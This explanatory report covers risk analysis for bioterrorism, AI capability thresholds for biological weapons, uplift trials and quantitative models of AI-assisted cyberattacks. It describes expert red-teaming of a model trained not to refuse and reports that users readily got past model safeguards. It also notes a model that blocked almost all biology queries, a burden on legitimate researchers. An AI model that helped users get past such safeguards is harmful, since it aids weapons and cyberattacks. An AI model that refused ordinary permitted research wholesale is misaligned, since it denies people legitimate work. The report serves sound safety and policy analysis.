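The panel also recommended *red teams*, groups of people who play the terrorists and may find options that the analysts have overlooked.

A fixed probability of attack is most misleading when an official must choose between defences. In an example with invented numbers, a group will attack either target A or target B. Half of attacks currently succeed, and a successful attack kills 1,000 people at A or 800 at B, so the average toll is 500 at A and 400 at B. Experts think there is an 80% chance that the group will choose A. The government can spend its whole budget on A, which reduces an attack's chance of success there to 10%, or split the budget, which reduces it to 30% at both targets.

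| Defence | Average deaths if A is the target | Average deaths if B is the target | Fixed 80% chance of A | Attacker picks the worse target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 400 | 480 | 500 |
| Whole budget on A | 100 | 400 | 160 | 400 |
| Split budget | 300 | 240 | 288 | 300 |

With the fixed probability, spending everything on A looks best because it appears to cut deaths by two-thirds. But an attacker who sees the new defences at A will move to B, so deaths fall by only a fifth, from 500 to 400. Splitting the budget works better against this attacker.

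### The case for assigning probabilities

DHS thought it unrealistic to assume that terrorists would always find the most damaging option. The US government had spent a decade modeling the consequences of attacks and still could not always predict them, and DHS did not expect terrorists to have comparable models. Terrorists would choose based on the damage they expected, and there were even fewer data on those expectations. The panel acknowledged that its approach would give a conservative estimate of risk, and said that the approach did not require anyone to predict what terrorists would do.

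DHS's objection changes the answer in the example. Let *q* be the chance that the attacker notices the defences at A and moves to B. If the government spends everything on A, the average toll is 100 + 300*q*. If it splits the budget, the toll is 300 whether or not the attacker notices, because A is still the more damaging target. Protecting only A is better when *q* is below two-thirds. The government still needs the probability that the attacker will respond to a defence, which the experts' 80% does not provide.

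DHS commissioned two risk analysts, Detlof von Winterfeldt and Barry Ezell, to examine the panel's objection. In a note that DHS attached to its reply, they argued that all probabilities depend on the current state of knowledge, so a defender can be 80% confident that a group will choose a particular option without supposing that it chooses at random. They recommended starting from current defences and re-estimating the probabilities whenever those defences change. They also thought that experts could more easily compare the likelihood of two attacks than give an absolute probability for either one.

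Of seven specialists polled, five agreed that event trees were useful for analysing terrorism, and two had reservations about relying on them alone. The poll was about the method in general, since the specialists did not necessarily know the 2006 assessment.

DHS added that the intelligence analysts had already considered terrorists' aims when giving their probabilities. The panel had seen no evidence that the analysts had examined the whole decision in enough depth. Even if they had, their probabilities were for terrorists facing the defences of 2006. That is reasonable for assessing the threat at that time, but the government also wanted help deciding where to invest. The 2006 study estimated the benefits of some defences by varying the chances of stopping an attack or treating its victims. Such a comparison can go wrong in the same way as the two-target example unless experts also reconsider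 the attackers' choices for each defence.

Later work uses ideas from both sides. Parnell, Smith and Moxley (2010), in *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis*, presented a bioterrorism model for adversaries who observe weaknesses and adapt their plans. *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* (2019) combines game theory and risk analysis without assuming common knowledge between attacker and defender. The defender assigns probabilities to what the attacker wants and believes, and works out what such an attacker would do. If the defender is 60% sure that the group will notice the defences at A and wants to kill as many people as possible, this method gives at least a 60% chance of an attack on B. Experts must still make judgements, but the probability of each attack now changes with the defences.

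### Later versions

In its 2008 assessment, DHS adopted some of the recommendations. It added indirect economic losses and damage to agriculture and the environment, and corrected the formula for repeated attacks. It kept the event tree and continued to report relative risk, but planned to start work on decision models in fiscal year 2009. A 2007 presidential directive had required DHS to produce an assessment that combined biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear threats.

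Emergency planners made limited use of this work. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* (2012) that DHS had spent at least $70 million since 2004 on more than 20 assessments of these threats. GAO found that the assessments directly informed only 2 of 12 response plans and indirectly informed another 7.

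No mass-casualty biological attack took place in the United States between 2006 and 2010, the period the first assessment covered. The original ranking gave only relative risks, so the absence of attacks could not confirm or contradict it.

### What this means for AI threat models

An AI developer can test whether a model helps someone complete a step in an attack, but such tests do not show how many people will try or which route they will choose. The model itself may change both. In the first section's example, a model that doubled each group's chance of success would raise the average from 0.1 to 0.2 successes a year. If the better odds also doubled the number of groups making an attempt, the average would be 0.4. A study that measures only how much the model improves participants' performance would miss the second doubling. But some of the new groups may have given up other kinds of attack,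 and an analyst who ignores this will overstate the total increase in risk.

Safeguards can also divert attackers, as the defences at A did. When a developer blocks requests for one kind of help, a determined user may rephrase them, plan a different attack or switch to another company's model. The developer should therefore estimate how much risk remains after the user has tried these alternatives, rather than count every blocked request as an attack prevented.

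Capability thresholds let a developer act without estimating how likely an attack is. AI developers' biological thresholds concern what a model could help someone do, whether or not anyone plans to do it. This is cautious in the same way as the panel's models, and DHS's objection also applies, since real attackers may not recognise or want the most damaging option. But DHS assumed that terrorists would have no expert analysis to guide their choices, and a sufficiently capable AI model could provide some.

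## Setting the threshold for help with biological weapons

The 2006 bioterrorism assessment assigned a probability to every choice an attacker might make. Anthropic and OpenAI based their biological thresholds on the narrower question of who would fail to make a biological weapon today and whether a model could get them past the point where they fail.

### From an actor to a threshold

Both companies begin by specifying whom the model might help. At the lower of two levels, this is a novice with some technical training, such as a science degree. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) includes this level because a model that helped such people could greatly increase the number of actors able to cause this sort of damage, and the company saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve to match.

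The next step is to find where that person would get stuck. For this, Anthropic consulted specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and elsewhere. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the work as demanding in both knowledge and skill, prone to failure, and often dependent on one or more bottleneck steps. The company withholds the details to avoid encouraging attempts. The specialists also thought a model would help mostly with long processes, over many exchanges. Anthropic therefore aims its safeguards at extended help and does not try to block every commonly available fact.

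A model then crosses the threshold if it substantially helps the chosen actor at the steps where such people fail. The table compares Anthropic's 2025 wording with the wording in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Each document has a lower level for novices and a higher one for more skilled actors.

| Threshold | Actor | What the model can do | Weapon |
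|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2025, lower | People with basic technical backgrounds | Significantly help them create or obtain a weapon and deploy it | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear |
| Anthropic 2025, higher | Moderately resourced state programmes with expert teams | Substantially improve their ability to develop weapons | Same |
| OpenAI 2025, "High" | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Give meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, that enables them to create a threat | Known biological or chemical threats |
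| OpenAI 2025, "Critical" | An expert, or nobody | Enable the expert to develop a threat, or complete the whole engineering cycle without human intervention | Highly dangerous novel threats; for the unaided route, regulated ones too |
| Anthropic 2026, non-novel | People with basic technical backgrounds | Significantly help them create or obtain a weapon and deploy it | Chemical or biological, with serious potential for catastrophic damage |
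| Anthropic 2026, novel | A well-resourced team | Replace the scarce experts the team would otherwise have to recruit | Novel chemical or biological, with harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse |

Small differences in wording can greatly change what a threshold covers. Anthropic's 2025 policy covers help to create or obtain a weapon *and* deploy it. Its report on the new safeguards, issued the same month, paraphrases this as obtaining, producing *or* deploying one. A model that helped only to create or obtain a weapon would meet the report's description but not the policy's. OpenAI's High level covers only help to create the threat. The words "significantly" and "meaningful" don't specify how much help counts, so each company has to decide that when it designs its tests.

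OpenAI's baseline is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic's 2026 threshold for novel weapons assumes a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. Both dates are fixed, which avoids risk creep, where small increases in risk from one model to the next can add up to a large one.

Anthropic's 2026 version replaced the state programme in its higher level with a team that has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, which the company considers a more realistic actor. According to the policy, only perhaps hundreds of world-leading specialists have the expertise to develop a novel weapon from design to deployment, and a team without a model would have to recruit one of them. A model crosses the threshold if it can do that person's job. This is more definite than "substantially uplift" because testers can compare the model with a specialist,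 although they need some of those few hundred people to do it.

### The evidence available in 2025

Four kinds of evidence bear on these thresholds. From least to most like a real attack, they are tests of a model's knowledge, experts probing the model, novices writing plans with and without it, and novices working in a laboratory. Each kind is more expensive and difficult to collect than the one before. In mid-2025 the companies had plenty of results from knowledge tests but almost none from novices in a laboratory.

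Knowledge tests gave the earliest warning. Luca Righetti, writing for the evaluation group METR (2026), recalls that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But such results depend heavily on which test is used and what the model is compared with. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports several tests of ChatGPT Agent, a model that could browse the web and run code. The model beat the average human score of 40% on 350 virology questions, but so did every other model tested, including the older GPT-4o, so passing that test could not distinguish a newly dangerous model from earlier ones. On questions about faulty laboratory protocols, ChatGPT Agent scored higher than earlier models but below the median of 19 PhD scientists. On multiple-choice questions about practical knowledge that people usually learn by doing lab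 work, it did better than about 80% of PhD-level experts.

In expert red-teaming, specialists try to draw dangerous help from a model and judge how useful it would be. OpenAI gave seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity three to five hours each with a version of ChatGPT Agent trained not to refuse. They rated its knowledge close to a specialist's and thought it could greatly help graduate students who already had laboratory experience. Less experienced users would still need practical skill and judgement, and some of the model's errors could delay semi-experienced people by months. According to The Stack, a technology news site, red-teamers testing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 saw substantially increased risk in parts of the process, but also critical errors that would have stopped many actors. Experts can notice such errors in a few hours, but they have to guess whether a novice would notice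 them.

Uplift trials replace that guess with a measurement. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) records that Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, listed no comparable trial for six other developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

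*Claude 4*, a technical primer on the models, reports that plans written with Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average, 2.53 times the control group's average of 25%. Anthropic had treated ratios up to 2.8 as acceptable. Each average had a margin of 13 percentage points, and the ratio is sensitive to the control group's average. If that had been 22%, the same score with Claude would have exceeded the limit. No model could reach 2.8 if the control group averaged 40%, because even perfect plans would score only 2.5 times as high.

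Building a weapon takes more than a good plan. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) calls these planning trials imperfect proxies because they leave out hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence. It also cites a similar 2023 experiment that found no significant difference between plans written with language models and plans written with the internet alone. Anthropic attributes the change since then to better models.

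### Acting on a threshold that nobody could rule out

Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed the company to keep a model under its ordinary safeguards only if it could show that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold. If it could not, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

The rule first mattered in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had not determined that the model passed the threshold, but the model's trial result was close to the limit, and some outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. The company released it under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections. These included classifiers, which are separate models that screen requests and answers and block a narrow class of help with biological weapons. Anthropic also described more than 100 security controls against theft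 of the model. It did not apply the same protections to the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, whose uplift in the plan-writing trial was 1.70. It left open the possibility of removing the protections from Opus 4 if later tests showed the model was below the threshold.

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later. It rated ChatGPT Agent "High" on 17 July 2025 but said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Its earlier models were already close to the rating. Each new one improved only a little, and OpenAI reasoned that small improvements could add up to crossing the threshold without any single one looking decisive. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee who thought a release without the extra safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, praised the decision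 in NTI's *Risky Business* as the kind of precaution that new technologies need. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same rating for the same stated reason.

These decisions shifted the burden of proof from showing danger to showing safety. Suppose a company decides that a model must not double a novice's chance of success, and a trial finds that it multiplies the chance by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 2.6. If the company acts only on proof of danger, it does nothing, because the interval includes 1, which would mean no effect. But if it has to rule danger out, it adds safeguards, because the interval also includes a doubling.

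The shift also gives a developer that wants to avoid safeguards a reason to pay for a larger trial. A small trial produces a wide interval around its estimate. That uncertainty helps the developer if it must act only on proof of danger, but leads to more safeguards under Anthropic's rule.

Taken literally, though, the rule could put every model at the highest level, because testers can rarely exclude anything completely. Both companies had to judge whether their models reached the higher threshold, and both concluded that they did not. OpenAI relied partly on specialists from the contractor Signature Science, who found no significant help with designing new, feasible and dangerous threats beyond what existing resources offered.

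### Novices in the laboratory

In February 2026 researchers published two much larger trials of novices using models from mid-2025. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) covered work done entirely on a computer. Ten participants without a science background alternated between working with and without AI models over two months. Another 47, with science backgrounds and programming experience, typically did one long task each, either with or without models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with an expert comparison, novices with models outperformed experts who had only the internet.

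The models working alone often did better still, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The estimate has weaknesses, however. Ten people supplied the answers for most of the task sets, some participants had tested language models before, and a few found questions online from two of the public tests.

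*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on the question in a real laboratory. Active Site, a non-profit research group, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to leading models, without safety classifiers, as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the construction of a virus from a known genetic sequence. They were given objectives but not told how to reach them, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used a model.

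The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four people with models managed it (5.2%), against five without (6.6%).

| Study | Participants | Work | Result with models, relative to the internet alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 pilot | 8 | Basic laboratory protocols | No uplift observed |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Groups of 8–10 | Written plan, up to two days | Score 2.5 times as high |
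| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 10 and 47 | Computer-based problems, up to 13 hours | Accuracy 4.2 times as high (2.6 to 6.9) |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 | Laboratory tasks, eight weeks | Completion rate 0.8 times as high (0.2 to 2.6) |

The last result does not rule out a moderate effect, because the trial had only nine successes in total, too few to reliably detect one. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, they had roughly a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A large absolute effect is less plausible, since by a standard calculation the two success counts are hard to reconcile with a gain of more than about seven percentage points.

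Other results from the trial slightly favour the group with models. On cell culture, one of the core tasks, 69% of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Participants with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

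The participants' records suggest why the models did not help more. Models often gave wrong answers about the sequences and materials needed for molecular cloning, and novices would have had trouble spotting the errors. Four in ten never uploaded an image to a model. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits the idea that people learn some laboratory skills best by watching.

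The trial may understate or overstate the danger. A determined attacker could work for longer than eight weeks, become better at using the models, or use newer ones. But the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to acquire materials or combine the separate tasks into one project. Their success rates are therefore poor estimates of how many novices could build a virus on their own.

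The trial came unusually close to checking Anthropic's May 2025 decision, because Claude Opus 4 was among the models available. It suggested that the written plans and knowledge tests had exaggerated the practical help, but its upper bound of 2.6 times was too high to establish that the help was negligible. The result arrived nine months after the decision, when Anthropic already had newer models to assess. In July 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as past the non-novel threshold but not the novel one, and kept the Level 3 protections.

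### Forecasting the risk of an epidemic

Uplift trials do not measure the number of attempts or the harm from each success, so researchers have asked experts to forecast the overall risk directly. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. The figure rose to 1.5% when the experts assumed that AI had gained several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

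Most participants expected AI to reach human performance on that test only after 2030. According to a TIME article reposted by WISH Pittsburgh, a model had already done so.

A decade without such an epidemic would not show which figure is right, because such a decade has a probability of 97% at the lower rate and 86% at the higher.

Righetti made a more explicit estimate in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, published by GovAI, an AI governance research centre. He assumed that AI would enable another 10% of science graduates to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza and help them plan an attack. Using historical cases and expert judgement for the remaining steps, he calculated that the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. GovAI equates this increase with 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, which implies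 an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Halving that assumed death toll would halve the additional expected deaths, regardless of the model's test results.

The laboratory trial, which Righetti later helped to lead, found no sign of a ten-point gain in completing all three core tasks, although the group with models was more than 13 points ahead on cell culture alone. The trial also gave researchers a way to score forecasts. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists, and 30 *superforecasters* (people with a record of accurate predictions).

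| Median prediction | Success without models | Success with models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the laboratory work best, but their estimates were the least accurate. The groups were small and this was one trial, so the ranking could be partly luck. Still, the trial comes close to meeting the requirement of Cooke's method for weighting experts, which is a checkable question similar to the uncheckable one being asked. The result gives some reason for caution about relying on estimates from subject specialists alone.

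After learning the result, the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their median probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 only slightly, from 0.3% to 0.2%. The survey counted an outbreak as large if it killed at least 100,000 people or caused $1 trillion in damage. When asked to suppose that a future trial found success rates of 5% without models and 25% with them, the forecasters gave a median of 0.7%. They evidently thought that laboratory skill was only one of the obstacles, since a fivefold increase in the success rate roughly doubled their estimate.

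Respondents disagreed widely around these medians. In the first round, a quarter put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. The second panel's initial estimate of 0.3% was the same as the first panel's baseline, even though AI had by then passed the virology test that had helped raise the first panel's estimate to 1.5%. This may be partly because the panels differed and the first had assumed other capabilities as well. But experts may also give more weight to a test while it is hypothetical than after a model has passed it.

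### Hands-on skill and the cost of waiting

One criticism of the precautionary decisions was that the companies had mostly tested knowledge, and making a weapon takes more than knowledge. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* questioned whether Anthropic's evaluations supported its decision on Claude Opus 4. It also found that models had quickly approached perfect scores on most published multiple-choice tests in this area. If novices fail for lack of hands-on skill, higher scores on these tests reveal little about the danger.

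Anthropic answered that hands-on skill might be a smaller obstacle than people assumed. In its 2024 pilot, all eight participants, including those without a model, did surprisingly well at basic laboratory work. In the larger trial, more than half of the control group mastered cell culture with only the internet, which supports Anthropic's suggestion for that task. But more than nine in ten people in each group failed to finish the whole sequence, so the trial does not support the suggestion for the sequence as a whole.

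The stronger answer is that trials and safeguards both take a long time. Setting up the laboratory trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work and cost $1.9 million, and developers released four new leading models while it was running. Righetti estimates that recent safeguard classifiers took teams of engineers months to build. A company that started building safeguards only after a trial had shown serious uplift would have a dangerous model in use, or waiting for release, until they were ready. The most direct evidence would be an attack, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its framework that new risks may call for significant safeguards against harms that have never occurred.

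Righetti proposes running in-depth trials about twice a year to check the cheaper tests that companies use for each release. Between trials, a company might carry somewhat more risk than it knew, but it could tighten its safeguards when the next result arrived. This works only if the company still controls the model, because it cannot add safeguards after publishing the model's weights for anyone to download.

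The evidence so far supports the critics on the size of the effect. Mid-2025 models helped novices much less in the laboratory than on paper. The decisions of 2025 were not necessarily mistakes, since nobody had the laboratory result then and the median forecaster expected models to more than double the success rate. But the argument for precaution weakens if the safeguards are burdensome and no result would ever lead a company to relax them. Legitimate researchers bear much of that burden. Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked, because dangerous work can look like ordinary research.

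Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) lists biological misuse among the activities the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to a news report carried by WDBO, a Florida radio station, unnamed users had sought help with research that could have led to biological weapons, including a request to make a virus more harmful. These cases provide some direct evidence that people will seek such help, but they don't show how many would have succeeded, with or without the model.

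For novel weapons, even the laboratory evidence is missing. Righetti expects trials with expert teams to be much harder to run than trials with novices, because experts are difficult to recruit, success in original research is difficult to define, and the work needs closer oversight. Anthropic has had to rely on methods further from real harm. In September 2026 MCNAIR, an outside reviewer, examined Anthropic's conclusion that Claude Mythos 5.1 was below the novel-weapons threshold. It found that the conclusion rested mostly on red-teaming sessions in which the model failed to show expert-level judgement and ideas.

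## Putting numbers on AI-assisted cyberattacks

Criminals break into company networks every day, and police, insurers and security firms record some of the results. Mass-casualty biological attacks are too rare to provide similar data. Cyberattacks are therefore promising for a full risk model, which puts a number on every step from the attacker's decision to the victim's loss. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, built nine such models with outside cybersecurity specialists and published the results in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025).

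### Four factors

Each model uses the first section's formula for expected harm, but splits the attempts per year into two factors, the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes per year. The other two factors are the chance of success and the loss per success. The table uses invented numbers to show how AI could change the result.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
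| Attackers | 100 | 120 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 8% | 1.6 |
| Loss per success | $1 million | $1 million | 1 |
| Expected loss per year | $10 million | $28.8 million | 2.88 |

AI raises no single factor by more than 60%, but the expected loss nearly triples. The result is also sensitive to each estimate. If the chance of success with AI could be anywhere from 6% to 12%, AI could multiply the expected loss by anywhere from 2.16 to 4.32, even if every other estimate were exact.

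The calculation assumes that attackers can use the AI freely. Murray and colleagues made the same assumption because people were still getting around the safeguards of leading models in 2025. They suggest adding a factor for access as safeguards improve. If attackers in the example had a 25% chance of getting past the safeguards, the expected loss would be $14.7 million.

### Choosing scenarios and estimating the baseline

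Each model covers one scenario, a combination of attacker, target and method. The attackers range from amateurs with a budget of up to $1,000 to the most capable state agencies, and the targets range from small businesses to critical infrastructure. In the companion paper on method, Murray and colleagues count 560 possible combinations, too many to model. The team favoured common attacks, dropped unrealistic ones, and kept only scenarios in which it expected AI to help attackers noticeably. The nine models therefore cannot show how often AI makes cyberattacks worse in general.

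The team then split the chance of success into stages, using ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour from the research organisation MITRE. Its 14 categories each cover a goal, such as getting into a network or gaining administrator rights. Analysts include a stage only if failing at it would end the attack. They multiply the chances of passing each stage, as in the first section's three-step attack.

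One scenario is a ransomware attack on small and medium-sized firms, in which attackers encrypt a firm's files and demand payment to restore them. They also steal data and threaten to publish it. For the baseline, Murray and colleagues assumed ten groups of about ten people, with each group making 200 attempts a year. They estimated the chance of success at each stage of an attack, such as 65% for spreading through the victim's network and 80% for encrypting the files and preventing recovery. Together, the stages gave each attempt a 6.4% chance of success. Each success cost about $0.8 million, mostly for recovery, so the expected loss was about $102 million a year.

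The sources for these figures often disagreed. One security company put the average ransom payment at about $550,000 and another at $2.73 million. As a check, the team calculated that under its baseline each criminal group would collect about $2.1 million a year in ransoms. If some 3,000 people worked in the trade and all earned at that rate, worldwide ransom payments would come to about $600 million, reasonably close to a published estimate of $813 million for 2024. But ransoms make up only a fifth of the modelled loss, and the check relies on a guess at the number of criminals.

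A specialist also reviewed each baseline. Murray and colleagues tested whether such reviews catch mistakes by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. The test was small, and deliberate errors may be easier to spot than accidental ones.

### From benchmark scores to probabilities

To estimate the effect of AI, the team needed an indicator for each factor. It considered more than 20 benchmarks and chose two. Cybench has 40 hacking exercises, each rated by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. In BountyBench, the AI has to detect, exploit or fix each of 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people for finding them.

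No data connect a score on either benchmark to success in a real attack, so specialists had to estimate the relationship. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues had tried this earlier in a two-hour pilot, reported in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025). They told participants that a criminal group had a 25% chance of creating and deploying working malware without AI, then asked how likely the group would be to succeed with an AI that could solve Cybench exercises up to a given difficulty. The answers suggested a chance of 30–35% with the models of the time and 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest exercises.

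Only seven people in the pilot answered every question, and the organisers excluded two participants who had misunderstood it. The participants worked in two groups, which drew different conclusions from the same exercises. One group reasoned that many criminals have limited skills, so an AI that could solve hard technical problems would help them a great deal. The other thought that real malware development involves many connected problems that the exercises leave out, and that few people know how to use AI effectively. Murray and colleagues concluded that more exercises of this kind would not help, because the groups disagreed about what the exercises measure. Trials like those in biology, which compare people working with and without AI, would provide more direct evidence.

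For the December paper, nine specialists each estimated ten factors in the ransomware scenario at five levels of AI ability, making 50 estimates per person. Each estimate included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the specialist's confidence that the true value lay in that range. The specialists then discussed their answers and revised them.

Some of these questions concerned quantities far removed from what the benchmarks measure. The specialists had to use an AI's skill with software flaws to estimate how many criminals would attempt such attacks, and its skill at Cybench exercises, some of which involve cryptography, to estimate the size of ransom payments. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that ransom size probably has little to do with either benchmark.

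The process was too slow and expensive to repeat for all nine scenarios. For the other eight, the team wrote profiles of five imaginary cybersecurity experts and had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as each of them. One human specialist then checked the answers for implausible values.

### Combining the estimates

A *Bayesian network* is a diagram in which arrows link each uncertain quantity to the quantities it directly affects. The probabilities for each quantity depend on the quantities with arrows pointing to it. In SaferAI's networks, arrows run from the benchmark scores to the factors and stages, and from those to the yearly loss. If an analyst enters a higher score, larger losses usually become more likely.

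*Monte Carlo simulation* finds the range of possible losses by repeatedly drawing random values from the experts' ranges, as in the 1975 reactor study.

In each round, the computer takes every value from the same expert. An expert who expects AI to have a large effect on one factor may expect the same of the others, and this procedure keeps those high estimates together. The 2006 bioterrorism assessment drew the values for different steps independently, so it lost such links between estimates.

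Sampling can give a very different answer from multiplying best guesses. In the simulated experts' estimates for ransomware with the AI of late 2025, multiplying the most likely values for each stage gives an overall success rate of about 11%, but the most likely overall rate in the samples was 1.6%. The ranges for several stages extended much further below the most likely value than above it, and a low value at any stage lowers the whole product. The team calculated the $102 million baseline above by simple multiplication, so it is not directly comparable with the sampled results below.

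### What the nine models showed

The AI of late 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios. The team modeled it as able to solve about 55% of the Cybench exercises and 12.5% of the BountyBench tasks. The largest relative increase was for amateurs who use phishing emails to divert invoice payments, because the simulated experts thought AI could already help research targets and write personalized messages. Expected losses rose further when the team assumed an AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks.

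For state espionage and for ransomware against large firms, the expected loss fell. The simulated experts thought that AI might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues also found a flaw in the answers: the language model often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline. This can lower an average even when the best guess stays the same. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the team's formula for the average was:

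average = (lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6

An estimate with a most likely value of 10 averages 15.8 if its limits are 5 and 50, but 10 if they are 8 and 12. The flaw could therefore make AI appear to reduce risk when the experts expected no change. It may also have hidden some of the increase in risk in other scenarios, so a ranking of the scenarios by uplift deserves little weight.

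No single one of the four factors was the main driver of the increase in every scenario. The team divided each increase among the factors using *Shapley values*, which here means comparing the logarithms of the multipliers. In the worked example, the higher success rate would account for 44% of the increase, the extra attempts for 38% and the extra attackers for 17%. In SaferAI's results, the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest driver. The simulated experts thought that attackers would lack the infrastructure to strike more often, or would attract the police if they did.

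The ranges were very wide. The table gives the simulated experts' results for ransomware against smaller firms.

| AI available to attackers | Low estimate (5th percentile) | Most likely loss per year | High estimate (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| Solves both benchmarks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The most likely loss is roughly twice as high with the more capable AI, but for the AI of late 2025 alone, the high estimate is about 200 times the low one.

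The human specialists who estimated the same scenario expected much larger increases in total risk than the simulated experts did, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. The two groups' probability estimates differed by less than 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because the factors are multiplied together, estimates 70% lower on two of them would make the total 11 times lower. The average of the human total lay above the middle half of the samples, so it also depended heavily on extreme results.

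Neither group was fully consistent. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less harm from a more capable AI, even though it could do everything the weaker one could. One human specialist gave an estimate a third of the baseline, and another gave the same answer at every level of ability. The human specialists sensibly became less certain as the assumed AI moved further beyond existing models, but the language model's uncertainty showed no such pattern. Nobody yet knows which group's total is closer to the truth.

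### Measuring the attacker's costs

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) drew on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven representative types of attack, including phishing, malware and attacks on previously unknown software flaws. For each type, they looked for *bottlenecks*, the stages that demand the most time, money or skill. According to Murray and colleagues, a stage counted as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the attacker's total resources. The DeepMind team proposed measuring how much AI reduces the resources needed at each bottleneck and tracking the results over time, much as statisticians track inflation with a basket of goods.

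Suppose one stage accounts for 40% of the cost of an attack and AI halves the cost of that stage. The whole attack becomes 20% cheaper, so an attacker with the same budget can make 25% more attempts. In the worked example, this would raise the yearly loss from $10 million to $12.5 million. The increase would be larger if cheaper attacks drew in new criminals, and smaller if the attackers ran short of suitable victims. Testers can measure a fall in cost before any attack takes place, but they still need a risk model to estimate the resulting harm.

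The analysis also exposed a gap in testing, which had focused mostly on whether models could exploit software flaws. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model from early 2025, passed about 6% of the tests of that skill but 40% of those on avoiding detection and identification. A developer that tested only exploitation would have missed the area where the model was most capable. Rodriguez and colleagues judged at the time that AI mainly helped attackers work faster and at larger scale, without giving them fundamentally new abilities.

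### Thresholds as probabilities

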